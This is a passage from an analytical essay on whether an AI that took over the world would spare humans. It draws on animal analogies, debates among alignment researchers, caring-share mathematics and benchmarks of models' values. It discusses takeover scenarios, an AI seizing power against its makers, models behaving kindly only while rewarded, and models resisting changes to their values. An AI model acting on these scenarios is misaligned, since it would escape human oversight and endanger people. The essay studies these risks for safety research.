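|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | House cat | Its owner loves it | The owner stops caring or can't cope |
| Livestock | Chicken | People want its meat or eggs | A cheaper substitute |
| Working animal | Sheepdog | It does a useful job | A machine that does the job for less |
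| Wild animal | Wolf | Nobody wants its land enough to clear it | A new use for the land |
| Protected species | California condor | People value the species | Loss of interest or money |

An AI that kept people for their work would treat them like livestock or working animals, and would have the same reason to get rid of them that farmers had for getting rid of horses. An AI that ignored Earth would treat people like wild animals. Pets and protected species are the only animals that survive because somebody cares about them.

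Caring about a species is also different from caring about its members. In 1982 only 22 California condors remained. By 1987 conservationists had caught every wild one. They bred the birds in zoos and released some of the young, and there are now more than 500. An AI that valued humanity only as a species could preserve it with 10,000 people, or about one in 800,000 of those now alive.

Judging by their numbers and total weight, animals seem to do much better when people want them than when people merely leave them alone. In Bar-On and colleagues' census, livestock make up about 60 per cent of the world's mammals by weight, humans 36 per cent and wild mammals 4 per cent. A later census from the same group found that dogs weigh about as much in total as all wild land mammals combined. There are between 700 million and a billion dogs but only about 250,000 wolves.

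Large numbers don't mean good lives, however. Farms hold more than 25 billion chickens at any one time, and those raised for meat usually die at about six weeks, although a chicken can live for years. Around three-quarters of dogs roam streets and fields, and in some countries people routinely shoot strays or throw stones at them. American shelters still kill roughly 600,000 dogs and cats a year. So even a species that people love can include many animals that nobody looks after.

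### Why people love animals

A neurologist's post on the science blog The NESS (2019) gives a common explanation of why people find animals cute. Human children need years of care, so adults evolved a strong response to the features of the young. Puppies and kittens trigger the same response, and people strengthened the effect by breeding wolves to look more like pups. An AI would have no helpless young to raise, so it would not acquire this response in the same way.

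Defenders of the pet argument can answer that humans are still evidence of what powerful minds can be like. They are the only highly intelligent species anyone has been able to study, and they love weaker creatures that do nothing useful for them. Americans spent about $150 billion on pets in 2024, around half a per cent of national income. That is a far larger share than an AI with the Sun's energy would have to give up to preserve Earth. Some people also work hard to save vultures and sharks, which look nothing like babies. And an AI that learned from human writing would have read a lot by people who love animals, so it might be more likely to feel something similar than a mind with no connection to us.

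This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superior mind could never love an inferior one. It is weaker evidence that an AI would love people in particular, because human affection is very selective. Farmers who loved their sheepdogs shot and poisoned wolves, and by the 1960s only several hundred wolves survived in the contiguous United States, nearly all in Minnesota. An AI with affections like ours might be just as selective, and might not favour humans.

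### Breeding instead of bargaining

The writer Gwern Branwen raised a problem for the second premise in his reply to Grace's argument that people would trade with ants if they could talk to them. People can already communicate with many animals, some of which understand rewards, but they rarely bargain with them. A film dog gets a biscuit even if she earns millions for her trainer, and if she misbehaves, people can breed a more obedient dog.

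Gwern's example of an animal that people could not breed to suit them is the Syrian wild ass. He says people drove it to extinction after they found a better riding animal in the horse, but about 4,000 years separated the two events. About 4,500 years ago, people in ancient Syria crossed male wild asses with donkeys to produce kungas, strong hybrids that pulled war wagons and cost several times as much as a donkey. Kungas were sterile, so breeders had to keep catching wild males, and they stopped once horses became available. The wild asses survived until hunters came after them with modern guns and motor vehicles. The last known animals died in the late 1920s, one of them in a zoo in Vienna. Because horses had replaced kungas, few people had a reason to protect the wild asses when they became easy to kill.

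One reply to Gwern is that many owners care what their pets want. They pay for animal psychiatrists, support companies that try to lengthen dogs' lives, and grieve when a pet dies. This is true, but an owner can respect one dog's wishes while breeders change what later dogs are like. People who love bulldogs have bred them with heads so large that, in one British survey, more than 80 per cent of litters needed a caesarean. Many bulldogs also struggle to breathe because their faces are so flat.

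Others suggest that the first wolves to live with people got a fair deal, since they ate better and kept most of their freedom. If so, the deal got worse for their descendants as people gained more control over them. An AI's power over people could grow much faster than human power over wolves did, leaving people only a short time as partners.

Selective breeding can also change an animal quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms, allowing only the tamest to reproduce. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human company, whimpering for attention and licking their handlers. By the twentieth, the share had risen to 35 per cent. Wild foxes might have taken longer to change, because the ancestors of Belyaev's foxes had already lived on farms for decades.

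*Are we the wolves now?* imagines an AI that breeds people slowly, first by encouraging couples with traits it prefers, then by introducing genetic changes in the name of preventing disease. Twenty human generations of this would take about 500 years. The essay asks whether this would be bad, since the people produced might suffer far less than we do, and notes that dogs are generally happier than wolves in captivity. Comparing dogs with free wolves would be fairer. Even if later generations were happy, the people alive at the start would have lost control over whether they had children and what those children were like.

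### An owner who could make a better pet

Dog breeders have to start with dogs, but a superintelligence could edit genes, rewire brains or design a new creature from scratch. In their discussion of horses for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares note that some of the remaining horses survive because people like them. They argue that even fewer would remain if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate.

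*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and others, applies this idea to people. Near the end, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. By 2035 it keeps engineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like offices, look at reports of what the AI is doing and excitedly approve of everything. Their approval satisfies some of the drives the AI acquired in training, and does so better than real people would, because real people sometimes disapprove.

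The argument that an AI would replace human workers also applies to human pets. An AI that enjoyed some quality in people, such as their gratitude or playfulness, would keep them only while nothing else provided more of it for the same land and energy. People evolved to survive and have children, so they are unlikely to be the best possible source of whatever an AI happened to enjoy.

But many owners love a particular animal and would refuse to swap an old dog for a healthier, more fun puppy, even a free one. Better artificial pets would probably not endanger the dogs they already have, though they might choose an artificial one next time. Some bereaved owners pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone a dog, which shows how much they miss it, but also that they may settle for a copy.

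An AI that was attached to people in this way would have a reason to keep them even if it could make something more pleasing. It might become attached to people it had worked with for years, which would help them, but most of the other eight billion could be like strays, which gain nothing from an owner's devotion to a different dog. Everyone would be safe only if the AI cared about each person, including those it had never dealt with.

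### Whether a pet has been spared

Even a loving owner may give an animal a life that few people would accept. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture about services that monitor and look after people, Jones (2026) compares the lives of different pets. A dog has everything provided but becomes dependent. A cat can ignore its owner and go out at night. A reptile can choose what to do within a carefully designed enclosure, and a caged bird is safe but can't use its abilities. A fish stays healthy only as long as its tank works.

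Many people would choose to live like the cat, but after a takeover the AI would control everywhere they could go. People on an Earth surrounded by a Dyson swarm would be more like the fish, since their sunlight and temperature would depend on the AI's equipment.

Owners also control whether their pets reproduce, and most American pet dogs are neutered. An AI could treat people the same way without killing anyone. They might live long, comfortable lives, but if the AI never let anyone have children, humanity would die out in little more than a century.

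Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects to humans becoming pets even if the owner is kind. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of their interests. On this view, being left alone is not enough for freedom, because the stronger party could change its mind. To be free, people would have to be able to challenge its decisions and, if necessary, stop it. They could not stop a superintelligence, so Sparrow thinks they would be unfree even if it never harmed them. He expects they would also try to please it, as dogs and cats do with the people who feed them.

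Someone who thinks freedom means only that nobody actually interferes would reject this argument. Others might accept it and still think a comfortable life without freedom is better than death. Sparrow could agree with them, because he is concerned with the earlier choice of whether to build a superintelligence. His argument does not show whether an AI would keep people as pets, but it gives a reason not to treat that outcome as a success.

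### Humans as objects of study

An AI that felt no affection for people might still find them interesting. When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible would favour humanity, because a world with people is more interesting than one without them.

Another version of the argument applies even to an AI that wants only to make gold atoms. Such an AI might one day meet dangerous aliens. Its own origins would be its best evidence about how other technological civilisations arise, so it would have a practical reason to study the species that built it. One defender of this view thinks people would remain useful to study for billions of years.

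But an AI would not need eight billion people to study humans. The likely error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so studying all eight billion people instead of a million, a sample 8,000 times as large, would make the result only about 90 times as precise.

Recordings would also meet some of the need. A person's genome, including both copies of each chromosome, takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, so everyone's genomes would fit in 12 billion gigabytes, about 1 per cent of the hard-disk capacity that manufacturers ship in a year. Detailed brain scans would take up far more, since images of one cubic millimetre of human brain needed 1.4 million gigabytes and a whole brain is more than a million times as large. An AI might therefore scan only a sample of people, or find a way to store less data per scan. In AI 2027, robots scan the brains of the dead for future study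 or revival, and no living humans remain.

A curious AI might want people to carry on with their lives and keep producing new art and ideas, because a living society could surprise it in ways a recording can't. This is the most attractive form of the argument, but a few cities or a simulation could be enough to satisfy its curiosity. The AI could also learn about possible aliens by studying other AIs or creating new kinds of life, which might teach it more than watching humans for longer. Its fascination might also fade once it understood life, as Schmidhuber expected.

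Curiosity doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Scientists learn a lot from mice, and they kill tens of millions of them a year. An AI that reran human history to see how else it might have gone would have to include the wars and famines.

Research chimpanzees in the United States did better once scientists stopped using them. The government ended its support for invasive research on them in 2015 and has moved many to sanctuaries. A law passed in 2000 forbids the sanctuaries from killing them merely because nobody needs them. But once most of the scientific interest had gone, they survived because people cared about them.

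### Building an AI that cares like a mother

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has proposed building this kind of care into AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that trying to keep AIs submissive would fail because they would be clever enough to get around any controls. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. Evolution gave mothers instincts that make a baby's crying hard to ignore, and Hinton wanted developers to give AIs something similar, though he admitted he didn't know how.

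Hinton's proposal differs from the pet argument in two ways. First, he does not expect an AI to love people by default, so he wants developers to make it love them. If they succeeded, the AI would no longer be indifferent, and it might not be misaligned. Second, a mother is attached to her own child and would not exchange it for a more charming one. An AI with that kind of attachment would not want to replace people with something that pleased it more.

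He also thought that most such AIs would not want to remove the instinct. A mother who could take a pill to stop caring about her baby would refuse it, because she wouldn't want the baby to suffer. An AI that could rewrite itself might keep its care for people for the same reason. But this makes mistakes harder to fix, since an AI with a slightly wrong version of the instinct would resist attempts to change it.

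Even after millions of years of evolution, parental instincts often attach to the wrong thing. The response that makes people look after babies also makes them buy puppies. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times the warbler's weight, even after the chick has pushed the warbler's eggs out of the nest. It does this because the chick's wide mouth and rapid calls trigger the same behaviour as a whole brood of warbler chicks. If developers rewarded an AI for responding tenderly to signs of human need, it might come to care about the signs and prefer creatures that showed more of them than people do.

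Even if the AI's maternal instinct were directed at humans, it might not treat them as adults. Good parents want their children to become independent, but humans might never catch up with a superintelligence. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's approach and called for AI that protects human dignity and people's ability to make their own choices. Mothers also favour their own children, so developers would have to make sure the AI regarded everyone as its own, including people who had no part in building it.

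## Whether caring very slightly would be enough

An AI that cared about people only very slightly might still spare humanity if doing so took about a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. Christiano made this argument in a 2023 exchange with Soares. It is one of the main reasons some researchers who fear an AI takeover still expect many people to survive one.

### Christiano's argument

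Christiano uses "kindness" to mean the share of an agent's resources that it would spend helping whatever weaker beings happen to exist get what they want. Soares prefers "pseudokindness" because the ordinary word has too many other associations. Christiano thinks people care a little about what actual cows want, and an AI that cared about actual people in this way would not be satisfied with replacing them with improved substitutes.

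Christiano's evidence is that humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know, would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on weaker beings. This is easy to believe, since a millionth of the world's yearly output is about $110 million and a single American animal charity, the ASPCA, spends more than twice that. People also kill billions of chickens a year, but giving up chicken would mean sacrificing far more than a millionth of what they have. Christiano claims only that people don't kill weaker beings for arbitrarily small gains.

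Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness to weaker beings, which would make it at least a million times less kind than humans. He finds such confidence hard to justify. Humans have a jumble of preferences, and an AI might too. The more preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them concern weaker beings. Training would put almost no pressure on an AI to lose so small a preference, because acting on it takes almost none of the AI's resources. AIs also learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and their trainers reward them for treating people well, or at least for seeming to.

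### Whether human kindness is a fluke

One objection Christiano expected is that nobody knows how to give an AI the values they want. He answered that humans turned out kind even though evolution was not directed at making them so.

Another objection compares Christiano to a Texan who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole, since every species might think that its own quirks are universal. Christiano agrees that this would be a good reply to someone who expected AIs to like art because humans do. But he argues that any species about to build a superintelligence would want to know whether it would spare them, so humans would ask this question even if they weren't kind.

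Another kind of objection is that human kindness is an accident. It might be a misfiring of instincts for looking after relatives and babies, a side effect of fitting the plan for a brain into a small genome, or a product of the moral norms people developed by living together. Christiano replies that machine learning also involves accidents, and he has seen no good argument that they are less likely to produce kindness. He adds that people can easily tell relatives from strangers and the weak from the powerful, yet care a little about all of them.

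Yudkowsky has listed about ten things that helped to make humans kind. For example, people needed to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep exact accounts of them, and used empathy to predict what others would do. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky concludes that aliens have perhaps a 5 per cent chance of being kind and AIs almost none. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if ten separate things each made humans a bit kinder, other minds will probably have some similar influences too.

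The chance that a new kind of mind would be kind depends partly on how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose there are ten causes, and each independently has an even chance of being present. The chance of kindness is 1 in 1,024 if it requires all ten, and 1,023 in 1,024 if any one is enough. One cause may well be enough for an agent to devote a trillionth of its resources to kindness, but some of the causes might have no counterpart in an AI.

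A further objection is that one example proves little. It can prove more than it seems to. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that kindness is rare and arises in one kind of mind in 1,000, and gives a 10 per cent chance to its being common and arising in nine kinds out of ten. After learning that humans are kind, they should put the chance that it is common at

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.001} \approx 0.99$$

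But this calculation treats humans and AIs as samples from the same pool. Someone who thinks that evolution and machine learning produce very different minds can accept it for aliens and reject it for AIs. One participant in the discussion did roughly that when Christiano persuaded him that evolved aliens were more likely to be kind than he had thought, but not that AIs were.

Christiano found one objection compelling. Humans evolved while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets cleverer. If evolution had gone on selecting among people who could see exactly when kindness didn't benefit them, kindness might have disappeared. Christiano thinks this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, but he agrees that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would lose it. An AI that spent most of its training helping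 customers would therefore be more likely to stay kind than one that spent it beating competitors.

### What the AI would do with its caring

Soares accepted from the start that people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on what existing weaker beings want and did so in precisely the right way. His main doubt is whether it would do so in the right way.

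The AI might grant people's wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would stay alive and well. Soares asks what it would do for a baby, whose present wishes don't include growing up. He would want the AI to work out what people would choose if they knew more and had thought for longer, an idea Yudkowsky named "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI might instead go by what people say they want, or by how they behave, and Soares thinks most of these alternatives would turn out badly.

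He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. If people met a young alien civilisation, he expects they would teach it about friendship rather than just grant its wishes. An AI might similarly want to turn people into something else. Even a billionth of its resources, which sounds too little to fight over, could go to something close to human welfare that the AI liked better.

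Christiano replied that people who find that their help is unwelcome usually try something else. He argued that an AI could notice that humans don't want to be killed without working out what they would want after ages of reflection. Another participant added that anyone afraid of harming the aliens could leave them alone. Soares answered that beings might welcome every step of a change and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers with enough power, for instance, might commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy.

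A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave the harder example of an imaginary planet where the conventional moral view is that it would be best to build a machine that turns everyone into paperclips, including the children. The commenter predicts that many humans would demand violent intervention. This supports Soares's view that human respect for other beings' wishes has limits. But the humans would intervene to keep the children alive, so the example is better evidence that a slightly caring AI would interfere with people than that it would kill them.

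By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than he had before that an AI would keep the humans who already exist and warp them to suit itself instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000, but hadn't decided how much higher. Christiano changed his mind less. He agreed that if an AI devoted only a trillionth of its resources to humans, it would matter whether people survived in their bodies or only as uploads, but he thought that with a billionth nobody would have to die. He also accepted Soares's broader point that AIs won't automatically share humanity's wider values.

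### Some human values, or all of them at a low weight

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book. They argue that an AI that held all human values weakly would eventually give people a small share of the future, once it had enough of everything else, but that an AI with only some human values might not. For example, an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might make people relive the same "best" day forever.

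An AI might also have something like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature. Yudkowsky and Soares think it might then preserve humans in an edited form. They point out that even people who love nature might get rid of agonising parasites if they could.

They grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI might pick up millions of preferences from its training, including one for free people getting what they want. They expect its other preferences to distort that one, and describe several ways in which it could go wrong. The AI might:

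- grant any wish, so that humanity dies as soon as somebody wishes for its destruction
- satisfy people's spite and desire for revenge along with their better wishes
- hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years
- count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals
- upload everyone into a simulation and leave them alone, so that the first person to master it becomes a permanent dictator.

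Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, and expect reality to be stranger. In most of them people stay alive, at least for a while, and one of them, being stuck with the values of the 2020s, might be more disappointing than terrible. So the list is good evidence that slight caring would not produce a wonderful future, but weaker evidence that everyone would die.

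### A fixed share or a single sum

A different problem raised in the discussion of the 2025 takeover notes is that "caring slightly" can mean two things. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, uses it in a relative sense, meaning that an AI would set aside a tiny share of whatever it has, such as a billionth. A commenter replied that an AI could care slightly in an absolute sense and spend nothing. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit money on apples.

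The difference is easiest to see with a little mathematics. Suppose an AI can reach $R$ stars and uses $x$ of them for humans. In the first case, it weighs humans against everything else in one linear sum. A star used for its favourite goal counts as 1, and a star used for humans counts as $v$:

$$U = (R - x) + vx = R - (1-v)x$$

If $v$ is less than 1, every star spent on humans lowers the total, so the AI does best with $x = 0$. This is true whether $v$ is a trillionth or 0.99, and however many stars there are. Such an AI would prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, but it would keep no humans if it had a better use for the resources they needed. If $v$ were greater than 1, it would spend everything on humans, so in neither case would it choose to spend a small share.

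The AI might instead value the survival of everyone now alive as a whole, at a certain number of stars. It would then spare them if doing so lost it fewer stars than that. On the estimates used earlier, delaying expansion by a month would lose about 20 billion stars, so an AI that valued humanity at a billion stars would let it die.

In the second case, the AI sets aside a fixed share $s$ for humans. One formula that produces this behaviour is

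$$U = (1-s)\ln(R-x) + s\ln x$$

The logarithms mean that each doubling of what the AI spends on a goal adds the same amount to its utility. The first few stars for humans are therefore worth a huge amount to it, and later ones much less. The best choice is the point at which one more star would add equally to either term:

$$\frac{s}{x} = \frac{1-s}{R-x}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad x = sR$$

The four billion or so galaxies within reach contain about 10²¹ stars if each resembles ours. The two kinds of AI would then spend very different amounts:

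| How the AI cares | Stars spent on humans | Would that cover a month's delay? |
|---|---|---|
| One linear sum, with $v$ = 0.99 | 0 | No |
| Fixed share of a trillionth | 1 billion | No, though it might pay for uploads |
| Fixed share of a billionth | 1 trillion | Yes, 50 times over |

If an AI that devotes a fixed share of its resources to humans discovered that it could reach ten times as many stars, it would devote ten times as many to them, while an AI that maximizes a linear sum of its values would still devote none.

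It is hard to know which kind of caring to expect. The commenter thought that fixed shares suit humans and parliaments but not agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for getting results. Another called it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be as insensitive to scale as humans, because that would damage many of its other abilities. Greenblatt answered that an AI's preferences need not be linear, or concern only how matter ends up arranged. Even people who mostly judge actions by their total benefits probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares left such preferences out of their model, and an AI that had them might spare people without setting aside any share.

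A mind with mixed motives might also divide resources among its drives by bargaining, as a parliament does. If each drive pushed for as much as possible, a standard formula from bargaining theory would give each a share in proportion to its weight, which is also the result of the formula with logarithms. But one drive might win outright. Another commenter gave about a 50 per cent chance that an AI would end up simply maximising its top motivation.

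Raymond Arnold, who helps to run the discussion site LessWrong, described two more ways in which an AI might care about people and still not spare them. It might care just as much about a vast number of other things, and at most a billion things can each get a billionth of its resources. Or it might put each block of resources to the use it valued most, and sparing humans might always come close but never rank first. Arnold thought the chance of being spared out of niceness should be put at no more than about 25 per cent, and his own estimate was much lower. Greenblatt later gave a chance of about 35 per cent that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive, for its own sake, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. On the figures above, a ten-billionth would cover a month's delay but not a year's.

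A fixed share could also fail through neglect. Greenblatt points out in his notes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny aims that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. An AI might intend to spare people but never act on it. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, partly because an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at handling small tasks.

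### Whether the caring would last

An AI that cared about people on the day of the takeover might not care later. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), Arnold imagines an unusually good start, in which the early superintelligences are fairly nice, defensive systems stop the dangerous ones, and everyone agrees to protect Earth. He still expects most biological humans to die, or to have to give up their bodies or their humanity, within about 10 to 80 years.

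His reason is evolution. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and in his scenario no single authority controls them all. Some will want as many resources as they can get, and one such lineage is enough to start a race. Once the solar system's spare resources run out, the AIs that take the most will leave the most descendants. AIs think so fast that one year might be like hundreds or thousands of years of human history.

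Arnold illustrates the temptation with the computer game Factorio, in which the player builds factories on a planet with native creatures. He tried hard not to harm them. When the only oil he could find was in the middle of one of their colonies, he spent a long time looking for another field. Later the creatures kept attacking one of his mines, and he noticed how easily he could wipe out their small camp and justify doing so. He didn't do it, but the experience gave him some sympathy for the founders of empires.

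The evolutionary argument is weaker if caring takes only a billionth of an AI's resources. Suppose two AIs reinvest everything they have, except that one uses a billionth of it to help humans. By the time its rival had doubled in size 1,000 times, the caring AI would be less than 0.0001 per cent smaller, so selection would barely favour its rival, as Christiano argued.

But during a race, caring could take far more than a billionth of an AI's resources. If two AIs were each doubling their industry every month, and one paused for a month to move people into shelters, its industry would end up half the size of the other's. The takeover notes list a race between AIs that can't coordinate among the cases where slight caring would not save people. AIs that cared would also have to defend Earth against any that didn't. A commenter on Arnold's post pointed out that if some regions of space could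 be defended against any attack, humans might survive even if they lost the rest of the universe.

Caring could also vanish by accident, because an AI that lost it would do no worse than before. If each new generation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it, 37 per cent of lineages would still have it after 1,000 generations, but only about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. But an AI can copy its goals far more exactly than an animal copies its genes, so the real rate might be much lower.

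Arnold suggests two defences. A nice AI could rewrite itself to remove any temptation to take what weaker beings have. A commenter doubted that it would, since billionaires could similarly bind themselves by giving away most of their money, and few do. Arnold replied that AIs would be far better than billionaires at changing themselves. The AIs that cared could also build permanent safeguards against the grabbers, but only while they still held enough power. Another commenter feared that anything strong enough to enforce such safeguards for ever could become an inescapable tyranny.

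Even without rivals, an AI might stop caring about humans after reflecting on its values. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, raised this worry in the 2023 discussion. He suspects that after enough thought he would see no reason to favour the beings that happen to be alive now over other possible beings. An AI might likewise decide to be kind to some idealised version of a human. Habryka compares this to people who stopped doing things for gods in the sky. They no longer thought the gods were real, so they didn't feel they had given up their values.

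Christiano doubted that most people would reason their way out of caring about those who already exist. Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would refuse to change itself in ways it could foresee leading to something horrifying. This is a good reply if the AI can foresee where its reflection is heading, but a much weaker one if it changes in many small steps that each look like an improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that an AI's preference for free people getting what they want would not survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself.

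### What current models seem to value

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have tried to measure what today's language models value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and used the choices to calculate a utility for each outcome. Larger models were more consistent. The largest had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes they checked.

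No developer would have wanted some of the values. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utility often rose with the logarithm of the number of lives or other goods at stake. The formula for an AI with a fixed share has the same shape, and an AI that added up such curves would spend something on everything it valued. But their questions were hypothetical and compared one good with another, so they don't show how a model would divide a real budget. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, which might help to preserve slight caring in an AI that had it but would make such caring harder to add to an AI that lacked it.

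Consistent preferences don't necessarily affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found similarly consistent preferences in seven models, and could predict about 94 per cent of the choices they had held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either a cause the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favoured cause only 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8 per cent, so they were capable of better work.

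*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also finds that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than their stated preferences do. The most useful tests of whether a model cares slightly are therefore experiments in which helping a weaker being requires the model to give something up.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models will use a little extra fuel to spare animals. Nine models each ran a pair of tractors harvesting corn. When an animal was in the way, the model could drive over it or use extra fuel, usually two units, to go round it. In a sample game, two units was about 1 per cent of a tank, and the tractors had enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4 per cent of the animals it met and also brought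 in more of its own corn than any other model. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, drove over 98.8 per cent.

These results depended heavily on the instructions, which told the models that their score would partly reflect whether they behaved as moral agents. Without that line, the six models that could reason step by step and gave comparable results drove over at least 84 per cent of the animals, and Terra drove over all of them. Even with it, adding four short points about how the tractor worked raised the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 from about 3 to 18 per cent. Sonnet 5 also drove over more of the animals when going round used more fuel, 17 per cent at one unit and 39 per cent at eight.

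A model that refuses to use 1 per cent of a tank to spare an animal could still care enough to spare humanity, because 1 per cent is ten million times as large a share as a billionth. The better evidence comes from the roughly one-fifth of encounters in which going round the animal used no extra fuel. Some models drove over animals even then, perhaps because they cared nothing for them or because they did not take a game seriously. DeepSeek V3.1 spared nearly all the animals, but it reasoned at one point that killing one was acceptable because it was only a game.

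A second test had no explicit trade-off. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on booking outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Choosing at random would have avoided cruel attractions 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 64.7 per cent, and the worst two scored 19 per cent. But the cruel option always matched the customer's request most closely, so the low scores may partly reflect obedience. When the instructions described the travel company as one that valued people, animals and places, scores rose by 17 to 77 points.

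Models did better on attractions whose cruelty gets more public attention. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent. This suggests they were largely repeating concerns they had learned from people. The two tests also ranked models differently. Of the four models that took both, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came first at booking trips and last at driving tractors. A model's concern for animals therefore seems to vary with the task, which makes it risky to predict how the same model would behave with vastly more power.

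How models treat animals is also an imperfect guide to how they would treat people. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) finds that when models have to choose between saving humans and saving animals, they favour humans even more strongly than human adults do. That is encouraging, but the models also give more weight than people do to an individual's mental abilities. A superintelligence that kept giving them that much weight might conclude that other AIs mattered far more than humans.

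In all these experiments, people wrote the instructions and the model had nothing to gain by deceiving them. After a takeover, the AI would set its own instructions, and it might have behaved kindly until then only because its trainers rewarded kindness. If it seized power against its makers' wishes, its training would also have gone wrong in at least one important way. That failure might have left its concern for people intact, but the good behaviour of models that have never had a chance to seize power can't show that it would.

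## Payment from outsiders, other reasons to kill, and estimates of survival

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if somebody else paid it to. People could not pay it themselves after a takeover, since the AI could take whatever they had. Aliens might be willing to pay, or humans in some other part of reality who had built a superintelligence that shared their goals. These outsiders would have to care about humans, but a few generous payers among a great many civilisations might be enough.

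### Selling humans to aliens

The simplest buyer would be an alien civilisation that the AI met as it spread through space. Soares thinks an AI that killed everyone might first scan people's brains and store the scans in case it later met someone who wanted them. Kind aliens might buy the scans and give the people in them somewhere to live. He stresses that humans would then depend entirely on the competence and compassion of strangers.

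An AI hoping to sell humans to aliens could wait a long time for a buyer. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that expanding alien civilisations are probably at least 100 million light-years away, because if they were common enough to be closer, one would already have reached Earth. If the AI and the aliens both expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. An AI that valued the distant future much less than the present would not prepare for such a sale.

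A patient AI would probably prefer scans of people to living people. Scans need fewer resources to store, and Arnold argues in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that they would appeal to more buyers. One alien might pay for a thriving human civilisation with its own star, another might want an untouched copy from the moment of the takeover, and a third might only be curious. An AI with scans could supply any of them, since it could rebuild the people later.

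Greenblatt agrees that a person whose scan nobody ever runs is dead. But he thinks running some uploads would take so few resources that the AI would do it if it had any reason to. He would also be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people would consider about as bad as death. Arnold replies that aliens could want so many different things that their wishes would seldom match those of the humans now alive. He doubts that trade gives people even a 10 per cent chance of straightforward survival.

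### Simulators who reward mercy

Matolcsi's main proposal does not require the AI to meet anyone. It relies on the AI's suspicion that its world might be a simulation, an idea that Rolf Nelson raised on a message board in 2007 and Bostrom later called "anthropic capture". Matolcsi turns it into a plan for any humans, or beings like them, who do build a superintelligence that shares their goals:

1. They settle a large part of the universe and set aside a small fraction of it for the plan.
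2. They run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world.
3. When an AI takes over in a simulation, they watch how it treats the simulated humans.
4. The AI passes if it leaves the humans unharmed, stops anyone from building another dangerous AI, and rewrites itself so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
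5. An AI that passes gets ten real planets to use as it likes, as long as it tortures no one. An AI that fails gets at most a computer to run on.

An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't tell whether it is taking this test. If it spares people, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is one of these simulations. Let $p$ be the chance that it is in such a simulation. An AI that wants as many planets as possible gains on average by sparing people when

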